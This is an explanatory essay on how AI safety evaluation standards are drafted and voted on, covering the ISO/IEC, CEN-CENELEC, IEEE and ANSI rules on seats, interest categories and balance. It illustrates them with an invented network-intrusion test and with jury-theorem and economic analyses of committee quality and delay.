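# Who Sits on the Committees That Set AI Safety Evaluation Standards

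## What standards committees do and why their seats matter

A technical standard is a written specification for common use, so that a bolt from one factory fits a nut from another, or a crash test in one country produces a figure that buyers elsewhere can trust. Electropedia's *standard* (2013) formally defines it as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Artificial intelligence now has standards too, including evaluation standards, which set out how to test an AI model or system, who should test it, or how to report the results. The committees that write these standards usually have few members compared with the number of firms and people the standards affect.

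Several kinds of organisation do this work. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are countries, represented by national bodies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has a wider membership, which *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) gives as 194 member states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. The IEEE is an association of engineers. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. Governments also convene their own groups. The European Commission did so for its code of practice on general-purpose models, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a consortium, national AI institutes work together in a network,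 and California legislators proposed a commission with seven seats. AI companies have also formed membership organisations that publish guidance on testing.

### From proposal to publication

The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026), the two organisations' joint rulebook, sets out the usual procedure most explicitly. If a national body proposes a standard for testing whether an AI model can break into computer networks, the committee's participating members, the countries that have committed to active work and to voting, normally have 12 weeks to decide. Approval requires two-thirds of those voting. In a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five of the countries in favour must also name experts for the project. Without those experts, the proposal normally goes no further, even if every member supports it.

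A working group then writes the draft. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, told ISO's committees that from October 2026 every project must belong to such a group. Its members are individual experts. Participating countries appoint most of them, and those appointees act in a personal capacity. An AI company engineer appointed by the British national body therefore does not officially speak for Britain, though she may still know what her employer wants.

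Once the group has agreed on a text, the whole committee has eight weeks by default to comment on it, and somebody has to answer every comment. The chair, after consulting the committee manager, then judges whether there is consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues, but not necessarily unanimity. The committee's leadership has a good deal of discretion because it decides case by case which interests count as "concerned" and whether the objectors form an important part of them. If they do, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but it need not succeed. Objectors can appeal, but they have no veto.

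The next stage is the enquiry, a 12-week vote open to every national body in the organisation, including those that never joined the committee. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted. A draft can meet the first condition and still fail the second. ITU counted 48 participating members on the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. If 36 of them voted for a draft and 12 against, it would meet the first condition with 75%. If 20 other countries also voted and six of them opposed it, 18 of the 68 votes, or about 26%, would be negative, and the draft would fail.

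A draft that passes without needing technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise, a revised text usually goes to a final six-week vote under the same thresholds. The rules bar technical changes at that point, so countries can only accept or reject the text as it stands. A project that has not reached this stage within 36 months lapses unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to a year.

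According to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*, national members in 34 countries pause their own work on a topic once a European project on it begins. In each country, a mirror committee of national stakeholders follows the European committee's work and decides what the country will contribute. Anyone with an interest may comment during the public enquiry, and the national members gather those comments and cast a weighted vote. After approval, each country must adopt the text as its national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it.

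Setting standards is slow. According to CEN-CENELEC, harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests in support of a law, take an average of 3.1 years to draft if the text is of European origin and 4.4 years if it builds on ISO or IEC work. Submission and official citation add another 1.2 years. A large developer can pay someone to follow a project for that long, but a small charity may struggle to.

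### How a voluntary text acquires force

Publishing a standard doesn't oblige anyone to follow it. Standards gain force most directly through legislation. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, as restated in the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, authorities presume that a high-risk AI system that conforms to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, provided that the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. Providers may meet the law in another way, but they must then demonstrate compliance without this "presumption of conformity", so many will prefer to follow the standard.

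The first standard to gain this status under the Act is EN 18286, on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the standard gives providers of high-risk systems a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the Act's article on quality management. Article 17 covers how a provider organises its work rather than how a tester should probe a model for dangerous abilities.

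Standards committees can affect a law even before they finish a standard. In July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit assessment and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of harmonised standards, which committees develop through a voluntary process. The legislators gave the same reason in the amending regulation.

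Standards can also take effect without legislation. A ministry or a hospital can require compliance in a tender, which excludes suppliers who cannot show it. A corporate customer can write the standard into a contract, so that departing from it becomes a breach. Auditors need criteria, and a published standard is the obvious source. If someone sues over harm, a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care may treat the standard as evidence of what careful developers do. Compliance is seldom a complete defence, but a developer who ignored the standard will have to explain why. In any of these ways, a firm can be held to a standard even if it never sent anyone to the committee that wrote it.

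### The choices inside an evaluation standard

Much of what an evaluation standard settles looks procedural. It may specify which capabilities testers examine and how hard they try to bring them out (known as elicitation), including which tools they use, how much expert help they get and how many attempts they make. It may also specify what access testers have, such as the product as customers use it, a version with the safety refusals switched off, or the model's internal workings. It may also specify what goes into the report and what result counts as a pass.

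We can return to the network-intrusion standard with invented numbers. The test consists of 20 simulated company networks, and the draft standard classes a model as dangerous if it breaks into at least half of them. With its safeguards off, the model breaks into any given network in 10% of attempts. Turning them on lowers the rate to 2%, because the model then refuses four requests in five. For simplicity, we assume that each attempt is independent of the others.

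| Version tested | Attempts per network | Expected break-ins, out of 20 | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | 1 | 0.4 | Pass |
| Safeguards off | 1 | 2 | Pass |
| Safeguards on | 10 | 3.7 | Pass |
| Safeguards off | 10 | 13 | Dangerous |

In the last row, a network counts as broken if any of the ten attempts succeeds, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Neither the change of access nor the extra attempts would change the verdict alone, but together they do. The pass mark matters as much. If the committee had decided that a single break-in anywhere makes a model dangerous, one attempt per network with the safeguards off would find the same model dangerous about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

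Technical knowledge narrows the range of sensible settings here, but I doubt that it picks out one of them.

A developer can reasonably argue that a test should measure the product on sale, because customers only use the version with safeguards. A third-party evaluator can answer that attackers try more than once, and that some find ways around refusals or steal the model. The evaluator also sells testing, so it earns more if the standard requires deeper access and more attempts. A small firm may care less about the threshold than about who pays for 200 runs. They also disagree about reporting. If the published result is only "pass", a reader cannot tell whether the model broke into none of the networks or nine.

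### Seats, votes and consultation

A company or charity's claim to be "on the committee" can mean different things. A seat is a recognised place in a group that drafts or approves a standard, and it may or may not carry a vote. In the ISO and IEC system, only countries vote. A country can also join a committee as an observer, which lets it receive documents, comment and attend meetings. Observers can vote at the enquiry and final stages but not on the committee's own decisions. The head of a working group may also invite a guest with relevant expertise to at most two meetings.

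Experts in a working group cast no national votes, but they have a separate power because they write the draft that everyone else responds to. If one of them puts "ten attempts per network" into the first draft, that becomes the default, and anyone who dislikes it has to argue for removing it. The timetable adds to this advantage. ISO/IEC expect countries to make their position clear early and call substantial comments raised at meetings counter-productive, and by the final vote the technical content can no longer change. The chair has no vote either, but judges whether consensus exists.

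People consulted on a draft standard may get a reply to their comments, but they cannot insist on a change. ISO and the British body BSI open their drafts to public comment, while others, according to AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, consult only their members or a selected group. In Europe, a national member that votes at the enquiry also confirms to CEN that the draft was available for public comment. An organisation without a national vote can still be involved well before the enquiry. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). That account comes from ANEC's partners and doesn't show how much the text changed as a result.

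### Quality and legitimacy

Quality is one of two criteria for judging a committee's standard. It covers whether the standard measures what it should and whether testers can apply it. The single-attempt test above is easy to apply but measures the wrong thing if the concern is a persistent attacker. A standard requiring testers to "make every reasonable effort" would be aimed at the right thing, but two competent laboratories could follow it and reach opposite verdicts.

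A standard is legitimate if those subject to it have good reason to accept it. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input and output legitimacy in government, and Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process between the two. For a committee, input legitimacy concerns who had a say, directly or through a representative. Throughput legitimacy concerns the procedure, including whether outsiders could see the drafts, whether the committee answered objections, and whether the chair's finding of consensus was fair. Output legitimacy concerns how well the result serves everyone it affects. For the intrusion test, that would include both the developers who pay for the runs and the companies whose networks are at risk.

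Output legitimacy overlaps with quality, since a test that misses dangerous models serves hardly anyone, but an accurate test can still lack it. If a very accurate test cost so much that only the largest developers could afford it, smaller firms would have a grievance that greater accuracy would not resolve. Input legitimacy does not guarantee quality either, since a large and varied committee may settle on wording vague enough for everybody to sign. A few skilled testers working in private may write a precise test that the firms subject to it see no reason to accept.

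## The rules that allot seats

Standard-setting bodies differ in what they count when they allot seats. ISO and IEC count countries, while IEEE counts people on some projects and organisations on others. Bodies that work under the American accreditation rules sort their members into interest categories and check that no category has grown too large. A large company can often gain influence in ways that a given rule doesn't count.

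Two sets of general principles apply to these rulebooks. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements, governments are expected to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so it matters which standards count as international. In 2000 a WTO committee agreed six principles for deciding this, which ISO and IEC list at the front of their Directives: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and a "development dimension", which concerns whether poorer countries can take part in practice. Openness here applies mainly to countries, whose national bodies must be able to join without discrimination. Impartiality means that the procedure should not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions.

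In the United States, Office of Management and Budget Circular A-119, revised in 2016, directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless using them would be unlawful or impractical. The body that develops such a standard should be open and balanced, follow due process, have an appeals process and decide by consensus. The circular defines balance as meaningful involvement from a broad range of parties, with no single interest dominating the decisions.

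Neither text sets a numerical threshold. A body that sold its votes or let one supplier decide would plainly fail to meet their requirements. A body that invites everybody but holds twenty meetings a year in expensive cities might well pass, because anyone is free to attend. The detailed rules have to cover what the two texts leave open.

### Countries

SC 42, the international AI committee, is a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint committee of ISO and IEC on information technology. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists 44 published SC 42 standards and 48 in development, including a series on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119. ISO recorded 31 participating countries and 16 observers in December 2020, and ITU later counted 48 participating countries.

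Each participating country has one vote on the committee, and nobody may vote by proxy. Luxembourg, whose mirror committee has 28 delegates, therefore has the same voting power as the United States or China. This prevents the few countries with large AI industries from outvoting everyone else. The voting rule does not determine who represents each country. ISO/IEC ask national bodies to take account of all relevant interests at home, and to consider abstaining if they have no national consensus, but set no quotas for membership of the mirror committee.

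The American mirror group shows how much this leaves to national practice. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the group's own page, listed IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia among its participants in April 2024. It also listed the tractor maker John Deere and the health provider Kaiser Permanente, which are more likely to buy or adapt AI than to sell it. Two other participants, Nokia of America and Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, have foreign parents. A multinational can legitimately join the mirror committees of several countries where it has subsidiaries, and so help form several national positions, each of which counts as one independent vote.

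The limit on working-group experts has the same weakness. The current Directives recommend that these groups be "reasonably limited in size". A committee may set a maximum number of experts for each participating country and liaison organisation, but it does not have to. If SC 42 set a maximum of three, its 48 participating countries could still appoint 144 experts in total. A company with staff in ten countries could have an expert in each of ten delegations without any delegation exceeding its limit.

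Working groups proceed by consensus among their members, so without the maximum, a country could send thirty experts and wear down the others, even though it has only one vote later on. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC1 Strategic Business Plan 2022* (2023) counted 4,500 experts from 36 national bodies across the parent committee's whole programme, an average of 125 per country. ISO and IEC also remove experts who are persistently inactive and don't answer reminders, and the country cannot reappoint them to that group for a year. This keeps the membership list accurate, but it is harder on volunteers with day jobs than on engineers whose employers pay for their time.

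Committee members' employers are hard to trace from public information. In November 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) named 13 convenors from 11 countries, who lead SC 42's working groups and joint working groups. The list gives each convenor's national body but not their employer, so readers can't tell how the posts are spread between companies.

Convenors serve terms of up to three years, which the committee may renew indefinitely. Chairs may serve no more than nine years in total. JTC 1 appointed SC 42's chair, Wael Diab, when it set up the committee in 2017, and ISO lists his term as ending in 2027. Either the management boards have allowed an exception or they count the nine years from a later date.

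Formal equality also means little to a country that can't send anyone. A participating country has to vote on every formal ballot and either attend meetings regularly or supply experts. If it fails to do so and doesn't answer a reminder satisfactorily within four weeks, it becomes an observer. For the parent committee's plenary in São Paulo in May 2026, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 participating countries and one observer, Peru. Nigeria and South Africa were the only African countries listed. This falls short of the WTO's development dimension, but voting rules can hardly fund delegates' travel.

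### Organisations without a country

Consumer groups, trade unions and industry associations can take part in ISO and IEC committees as liaisons. Category A liaisons work with the whole committee. They can comment, propose new projects, appoint experts and provide a working group's leader, but they cannot vote. Category C liaisons join a single working group and cannot lead it. An applicant for either category must be a non-profit with relevant expertise and a process for consulting its stakeholders, and two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve the application.

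ISO lists 25 category A liaisons for SC 42. They include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and Small Business Standards, so consumers, workers and small firms each have at least one organisation that can send experts to the drafting groups. The three category C liaisons are the European Parliament, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, and the TIC Council, which represents testing, inspection and certification companies.

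The non-profit condition prevents a developer from holding a liaison seat itself, but developers can still act through an association, because ISO and IEC expressly accept manufacturers' associations and industrial consortia. MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks, and the Partnership on AI are category A liaisons with AI companies among their members. A company in such a body could have two employees in the same working group, one through a national delegation and one through the liaison. The group would then hear from the same employer twice, though the reason may be innocent, since the second employee may know the most about benchmarks.

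### Weighted votes in Europe

CEN and CENELEC also vote by country, but on draft standards they give larger countries more weight. In an invented example, five countries hold 30, 28, 12, 7 and 3 votes, and a draft needs 70% of the 80 votes, which is 56. The two largest countries have 58 votes together, so they can pass a draft against the other three. Either of them can also block it alone, because the other four countries have at most 52 votes.

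Weighting prevents a group of small countries from imposing a text on most of Europe's population. It also makes a few mirror committees much more valuable to anyone who wants to influence the result. In the invented example, a company that wants to stop a draft only has to persuade one large country. Under the ISO and IEC rules, if all 48 participating countries and no others voted, it would need 13 of them to vote against the draft to bring negative votes above a quarter.

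The weights are assigned to countries, regardless of which interests formed the national view. The mirror committees can be very open. Hilding and Fischer (2024), in *European AI standardization and the AI Act*, told a Danish audience that everyone could join JTC 21's work through the mirror committee at Danish Standards, where both worked. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) lists consumers, unions, researchers, charities, small firms and testing laboratories among those the committee should seek out. The plan promises outreach and reserves no places, although EU law separately obliges the European bodies to encourage some of these groups to take part. Open access also helps a company with offices in several large countries, because it can attend each country's mirror committee as a local business.

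### People or organisations

IEEE has no national delegations and runs projects by one of two methods. Under the individual method, each participant votes on their own behalf, and under the entity method, each participating organisation has one vote, however many employees it sends.

Individual voting helps university researchers and independent testers, who can join without an institution's backing. It also gives a company that sends ten engineers ten votes. All ten are supposed to use their own judgement, and some will, but others may side with the employer that pays their travel costs. IEEE faced this problem in its 802.20 working group on mobile broadband. It suspended the group in 2006 after complaints about transparency and favouritism towards one company, and in 2007 switched it from one vote per person to one vote per organisation.

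The entity method removes the reward for sending more people, but people can still dispute what counts as an organisation. ASTM International, another American standard-setting body, defines a member as an individual, an organisation or "a primary division of an organization", and each organisational member names one representative. Under that definition, a conglomerate with four primary divisions could hold four memberships, while a specialist testing firm could hold one. Whether the four memberships would bring four votes on a given committee depends on its voting rules.

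One vote per organisation gives a two-person evaluator the same weight as a developer with thousands of staff. Developers may object that they bear most of the burden of a bad standard. The evaluator can reply that a developer's size already gives it more influence, because it can write more drafts and attend more meetings. The rule also doesn't account for self-employed consultants whose main client is already on the committee.

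### Interest categories

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits other bodies to write standards and approves the results as American National Standards. Its domestic balance rules are in the Essential Requirements, which ANSI (2025) last revised. ANSI (2026) told accredited bodies in February that the 2025 edition remained in effect unchanged. ANSI also provides SC 42's secretariat, but these rules don't govern votes there.

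Anyone with a direct and material interest may participate. The ANSI-accredited body may not impose undue financial barriers, make a vote depend on membership of an organisation, or unreasonably restrict voting by technical qualifications. The group that votes on the text, which ANSI calls the consensus body, should have a balance of interests. The usual test is that no interest category makes up more than one-third of the group for safety-related standards, or a majority for other standards.

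On a committee of 21, developers can therefore hold up to seven seats if an evaluation standard is "safety-related" and up to ten if it is not. A test for whether a model can help someone break into a hospital's network is surely safety-related. A standard format for reporting benchmark scores could be classified either way, even though regulators might later rely on those scores.

The one-third ceiling is also flexible. ANSI introduces it with the word "historically", and its Executive Standards Council can approve a different formula. If a group exceeds the ceiling and has no approved alternative, the accredited body must conduct "outreach to achieve balance". A group with nine developers out of 21 would have to look for other members, but it wouldn't have to remove any developers. If nobody suitable came forward, it could cite the invitations it had sent as evidence of outreach.

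ANSI treats dominance separately from balance. No single category, person or organisation may dominate the process through superior leverage, strength or representation to the point of shutting out fair consideration of other views. This covers influence that a head count would miss, such as one company writing all the drafts. But nobody has to test for dominance unless an interested party alleges it in writing. A small evaluator that depends on a developer for access to models may be reluctant to sign a complaint against that developer.

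Someone also has to define the interest categories. ANSI requires accredited bodies to consider at least producers, users and a general interest group, and suggests others such as consumers, labour, regulators, testing laboratories and the directly affected public. The categories vary with the subject. A recent notice published by ANSI for a standard on repairing medical devices uses industry, regulatory, users and general interest. The standard covers both original manufacturers and independent repairers, who are often rivals. If both count as industry, they share one allowance of seats, whereas separate categories would give each group its own.

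Another ANSI notice, for a proposed standard on cash machines, lists banks, armoured carriers, hardware manufacturers and software providers as stakeholders. It gives only three categories (consumer, producer and general interest), so the organisers evidently thought that some of those four kinds of business belonged in the same category.

The usual membership categories are harder to apply to AI evaluation. *Classification of Committee Members*, from IAPMO, an American body that writes plumbing codes, defines a manufacturer as a maker or marketer of an affected product, and a user as an entity that is subject to the document or voluntarily uses it. For plumbing, these definitions mostly separate the people who sell pipes from the people who use them. With an AI evaluation standard, a developer fits both definitions because it makes the product being tested and is subject to the document.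 A third-party evaluator that applies the standard is also a user, so the "user" category could contain both the companies being tested and the companies testing them.

Standards bodies can use their discretion to correct some of this. Under IAPMO's *Regulations Governing Committee Projects*, its standards council may decide that a new classification needs representation and make appointments in the public interest. A council could use that power to seat hospitals on a committee about network intrusion, or to give more seats, under a new label, to an interest that already has its full share. ANSI forbids bodies to create categories "for the purpose of avoiding balance requirements", but an objector would have to show that this was the purpose, and almost any new category has an innocent explanation.

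ANSI's rules normally place a consultant in the category of the employer or sponsor she represents, so a consultant whom a developer pays to attend should count as a developer. Members must also disclose funding from the accredited body or from others, so that the body can decide whether the funding affects their classification. But ANSI defines a sponsor as someone who pays specifically for participation in the standards work. An evaluation company that earns most of its income from one developer, but covers its own costs of participating, has no sponsor under that definition. Whether the fees it earns from the developer count as "funding" is a matter of interpretation.

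People without seats have some rights. If someone objects during public comment and the accredited body cannot resolve the objection, it must explain its decision in writing and tell the objector how to appeal. It must also report the unresolved objection to the voting members, who can then change their votes. But an appellant has to prove that the procedure harmed her.

These rules apply only to documents submitted for approval as American National Standards, so a group can avoid them by publishing the same text as "guidance". They can also bind a government body. NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) make the Essential Requirements the controlling document when NIST's Information Technology Laboratory develops such a standard.

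### Fire codes and the wider membership

The US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) has more than 250 volunteer technical committees and allows no interest group more than a third of the seats on any one of them, according to *NFPA Seeks Technical Committee Members* in the trade magazine Engineered Systems.

How much a ceiling like this achieves depends on whether the committee can grow. Suppose ten of 21 members are manufacturers. An open committee can add nine people from other categories, which reduces the manufacturers to a third of 30 members without removing anybody. If the committee is fixed at 21, three manufacturers have to give up their seats. A size limit therefore makes the ceiling stricter, and it keeps meetings manageable. But a newcomer with a good claim may have to wait for somebody to leave, which tends to favour the interests that arrived first.

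NFPA's committee doesn't decide alone either. Anyone may comment on its drafts, and some proposed amendments go to a meeting of the association's wider membership. According to PHCPPros' *NFPA's New Regulations for Standards Development*, a simple majority carries a motion there, and some successful motions then go back to the technical committee for a ballot. At the 2026 meeting, members passed an amendment to the code for fuel-dispensing facilities by 128 votes to 73 (NFPA, 2026).

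A vote like that can correct a committee that has become too comfortable. It also lets people get around the committee's balance, because a simple majority at a meeting depends on who attends. Steel-conduit makers did this at NFPA's 1980 meeting by recruiting new members to vote down a rival plastic product, which led to an antitrust case. The 2026 amendment passed by 55 votes, so 55 more votes against it would have produced a tie and defeated it.

 

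### A committee of 21

The network-intrusion test from earlier shows how these rules combine. A committee of 21 is writing it as a safety-related standard, and no interest category may hold more than seven seats. The organisers recognise three categories: developers, deployers (companies that build developers' models into their own products) and consultancies. Seven applicants from each category fill the committee.

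No category has exceeded the ceiling, yet the committee has no hospital patient, trade union, public authority or university. The ceiling limits how many seats each category can take but, unlike fixed seats of the kind proposed in California, doesn't reserve any for other groups. With 21 seats, three categories can fill the committee by taking seven each. With 22, the ceiling would still be seven, and the organisers would have to find at least one person from a fourth category.

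Suppose that a committee has 21 members, seven from each of three categories, and uses the voting rule ANSI gives as an example, under which a majority of members must take part and two-thirds of those voting must approve. If everyone votes, a standard needs 14 votes. No category can pass or block a standard alone, but any two can pass one over the third's opposition. If only 11 members vote, eight votes are enough, so members whose employers pay them to attend have an advantage that the seat count doesn't show.

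The organisers then check who owns each member and where its money comes from. Three of the deployers are subsidiaries of developers. A developer's grant pays for one consultancy's place on the committee, and three other consultancies earn more than half their income from developers. In the table, the organisers move each of these members into the developers' column as they trace more kinds of link.

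| Links traced | Developers and linked members | Other deployers | Other consultancies | Result if all 21 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 | Within the ceiling |
| Ownership | 10 | 4 | 7 | Over the ceiling, and able to block |
| Ownership and funding | 11 | 4 | 6 | A majority |
| Ownership, funding and main clients | 14 | 4 | 3 | Able to pass a standard alone |

Every row has the same people and seats. ANSI's rule on sponsors would probably apply to the consultancy with the grant. Its instruction to classify members by their employers' "business or other interests" might apply to the subsidiaries, if the organisers chose to read it that way. The three consultancies with developer clients are the hardest to classify.

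Tracing firms to their owners and clients can go too far. A subsidiary will usually follow its parent, but a consultancy may disagree with its clients. On this standard it has a reason to disagree, because more thorough testing brings it work that developers pay for. Counting evaluators as developers would therefore group opponents on the central question together. Few evaluators can avoid taking money from developers, who are the main buyers of model testing, so a rule that counted every firm with a developer client as a developer would leave few experienced testers in any other category.

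The organisers could set a threshold, such as half of a firm's income, but firms could then arrange to stay just below it. The organisers would also need to see accounts that private companies don't normally show to a standards committee. Requiring disclosure without reclassification would be less demanding and would let other members discount what a firm says, but it wouldn't change how votes are distributed.

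Category ceilings can also fail to prevent concentration in a single company. If five of the seven linked members depend on the same developer, that developer has six seats including its own, or 29% of the committee. A separate one-third limit for each company would allow this even if every link were traced, but a limit of one or two seats per corporate group would prevent it.

If the organisers count all 14 linked members as developers and enforce the ceiling, seven of them must leave. The organisers then need seven replacements who understand network-intrusion testing, have the time and don't depend on a developer for their living.

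## How a committee's size and make-up affect the quality of its standard

Replacing seven linked members with seven independent ones would change who controls the vote. Any improvement to the intrusion test would depend on what the new members know and whether they make different mistakes from the people already there. The French mathematician Condorcet published the oldest mathematical treatment of this problem, his jury theorem, in 1785.

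### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, when one option is correct. Each member has the same probability p of choosing it. The votes are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. For an odd number of members n, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

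where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n.

Suppose seven members vote on whether one attempt per network is enough to find a dangerous model, and each independently gets questions like this right 70% of the time. The majority will be right about 87% of the time, compared with 78% for three such members and 97% for 21. Larger committees do worse, however, if each member is right less than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of seven is right 29% of the time and a majority of 21 only 17%.

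The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes Condorcet's result as the first and simplest of a family of theorems. Others change the type of choice, the voting procedure or the assumptions about the voters. For standards committees, the assumption that members vote independently probably matters most. The table shows what happens to the committee of seven when some members always vote alike.

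| Members who always vote alike | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 70% |

If four members of a seven-person committee always vote alike, the other three can't affect a majority decision, and the committee is exactly as reliable as any one of the four. The four may vote alike without planning to, because they trained in the same laboratory or rely on the same benchmark.

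Giving members better evidence doesn't fully solve the problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' competence and their independence are in tension. Suppose everyone on the committee reads the same study of how models attack networks. The study makes each of them a better judge, but if there is a one in ten chance that it misleads most of its readers, even an enormous committee will be wrong about one time in ten. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that larger groups tend to be more reliable, but they think the stronger conclusion, that huge groups are infallible, rests on unjustified premises.

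Under a two-thirds rule, an option needs five of the seven votes to be adopted. The original committee of independent members then adopts the right answer 65% of the time and the wrong one only 3% of the time, compared with 13% under majority rule. In the remaining 32% of cases, neither side has enough votes and the members have to return to discussion.

### Members with a stake in the answer

In Condorcet's jury theorem, voters all want the right answer and choose between options that someone else has set. Members of a drafting committee write the options themselves and can trade concessions. A developer might accept a more detailed reporting format in return for fewer attempts per network. If half the members want one attempt and half want ten, they may settle on five, even though nobody thinks five is right.

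Some members will also earn more under one answer than the other. Suppose that ten attempts is correct, but some of the seven members vote for one attempt whatever the evidence. The others are independent and right 70% of the time, as before. With one such member, the majority is right 74% of the time. With two, this falls to 53%, and with three, to 24%, because all four of the others must then be right. ANSI's usual one-third limit for safety-related standards would allow two such members. If one attempt were enough, a committee with three of them would be right 99% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to evaluators who vote for more testing regardless of the evidence.

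Members with a stake in the standard may also be the best informed. Suppose two developers on a seven-member committee describe how their models behave under test, and this raises the other five members' accuracy from 70% to 85%. Even if both developers then vote for the wrong answer, the committee is right 84% of the time, compared with 53% without their information. If the developers instead gave the same information as witnesses and seven other people voted, each with 85% accuracy, the committee would be right 99% of the time.

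That comparison assumes that developers would be just as frank without a vote, which seems optimistic. A company with no say in the standard has less reason to send its best engineer, and it can choose which test results to show. Committees often seat interested parties partly for this reason.

### What economists have measured

Economists who study standards committees have mostly measured delay, which is easy to quantify. The central study, *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010), is the working version of an article that the *American Economic Review* published in 2012. It examines the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards used to run the internet. Anyone can submit a draft to an IETF working group. Members debate it at meetings and on mailing lists until the chair decides that they have reached "rough consensus", which requires agreement from well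 over half of the active participants.

The IETF's first meeting, in 1986, drew 21 people, and by 2001 its meetings regularly drew more than 2,000, according to Simcoe's *Delay and de jure standardization* (2006). The share of participants from private companies rose from about half in 1993 to over 80% by 2001. Standards also took longer to agree, and Simcoe wanted to know whether companies' commercial stakes were the reason.

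He collected 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003. To estimate the commercial stakes in each working group, he used the share of email domains on its mailing list that were dot-com or dot-net, which he called the "suit-to-beard ratio". Difficult technologies might both attract companies and take longer to standardise, so he compared standards with the informational and experimental documents that the IETF publishes through the same process but doesn't endorse. Companies have little reason to fight over these. On average, standards took 774 days and the other documents took 595.

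In Simcoe's main estimate, each extra percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the comparison documents. Company participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of nearly eight months.

The eight-month figure is the difference between two trends. For each extra point of company participation, standards took about 4.5 days longer and the comparison documents took about 3.3 days less. The eight months therefore include time that standards would have saved if they had followed the same trend as the other documents. For standards alone, Simcoe found a delay of 4.2 days per point, or about four months in total. His other comparisons between the two groups gave estimates of 5.4 to 12.3 days per point. All the estimates associate company participation with delay, but the size of the delay is less certain than the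 eight-month figure suggests.

In Simcoe's main estimate, standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer. The difference fell to about three months, and was no longer statistically significant, when he compared documents within the same working group. He attributes the delay to these authors having little to trade. A large company works on many standards and can give way on one to gain something on another, while a professor may have only one proposal. If he is right, a charity may slow down an AI committee even when the charity has no commercial interest in the result.

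Simcoe's data do not establish whether larger committees are slower. In his theoretical model, where every member sponsors a rival proposal, adding members can lengthen or shorten the delay. As the committee becomes very large, each member has less chance of winning and so less reason to hold out. He did not test this prediction.

### What waiting can achieve

Delay can help a committee choose the better proposal. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) analyses a contest in which two firms each sponsor a proposal and only the sponsor knows how good it is. The firms can't compromise or pay each other, so they wait until one gives in. A firm with a better proposal gains more from winning and holds out longer. The better proposal therefore wins, but the firms lose time finding out which one it is.

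The value lost to delay depends on how much more the winner gains than the loser. The winner receives W times the quality of the chosen proposal, and the loser receives L times that quality. Farrell and Simcoe measure vested interest as v = (W − L)/L. When quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, their formula for the share of the standard's value that remains after the delay is (1 − q²)ᵛ, where q is the quality of the losing proposal.

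| Quality of the losing proposal | Value lost if the winner gets 1.5 times the loser's share | Value lost if the winner gets three times the loser's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 87% |

The waste is greatest in the bottom row. Both proposals are good, since the winner's quality must lie between 0.8 and 1, yet the firms can lose most of the value while deciding between them.

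A neutral member can help even without knowing which proposal is better, by letting the contest run for a while and then choosing at random. In the same example, the best time to step in is when proposals with a quality below 1/(1 + 2v) have dropped out. If the winner gets three times the loser's share, v is 2 and the cut-off is 0.2. Eliminating the worst proposals in this way would waste 8% of the value. Few bodies committed to consensus could openly choose at random, but Farrell and Simcoe suggest that a neutral participant with a deciding vote could have a similar effect.

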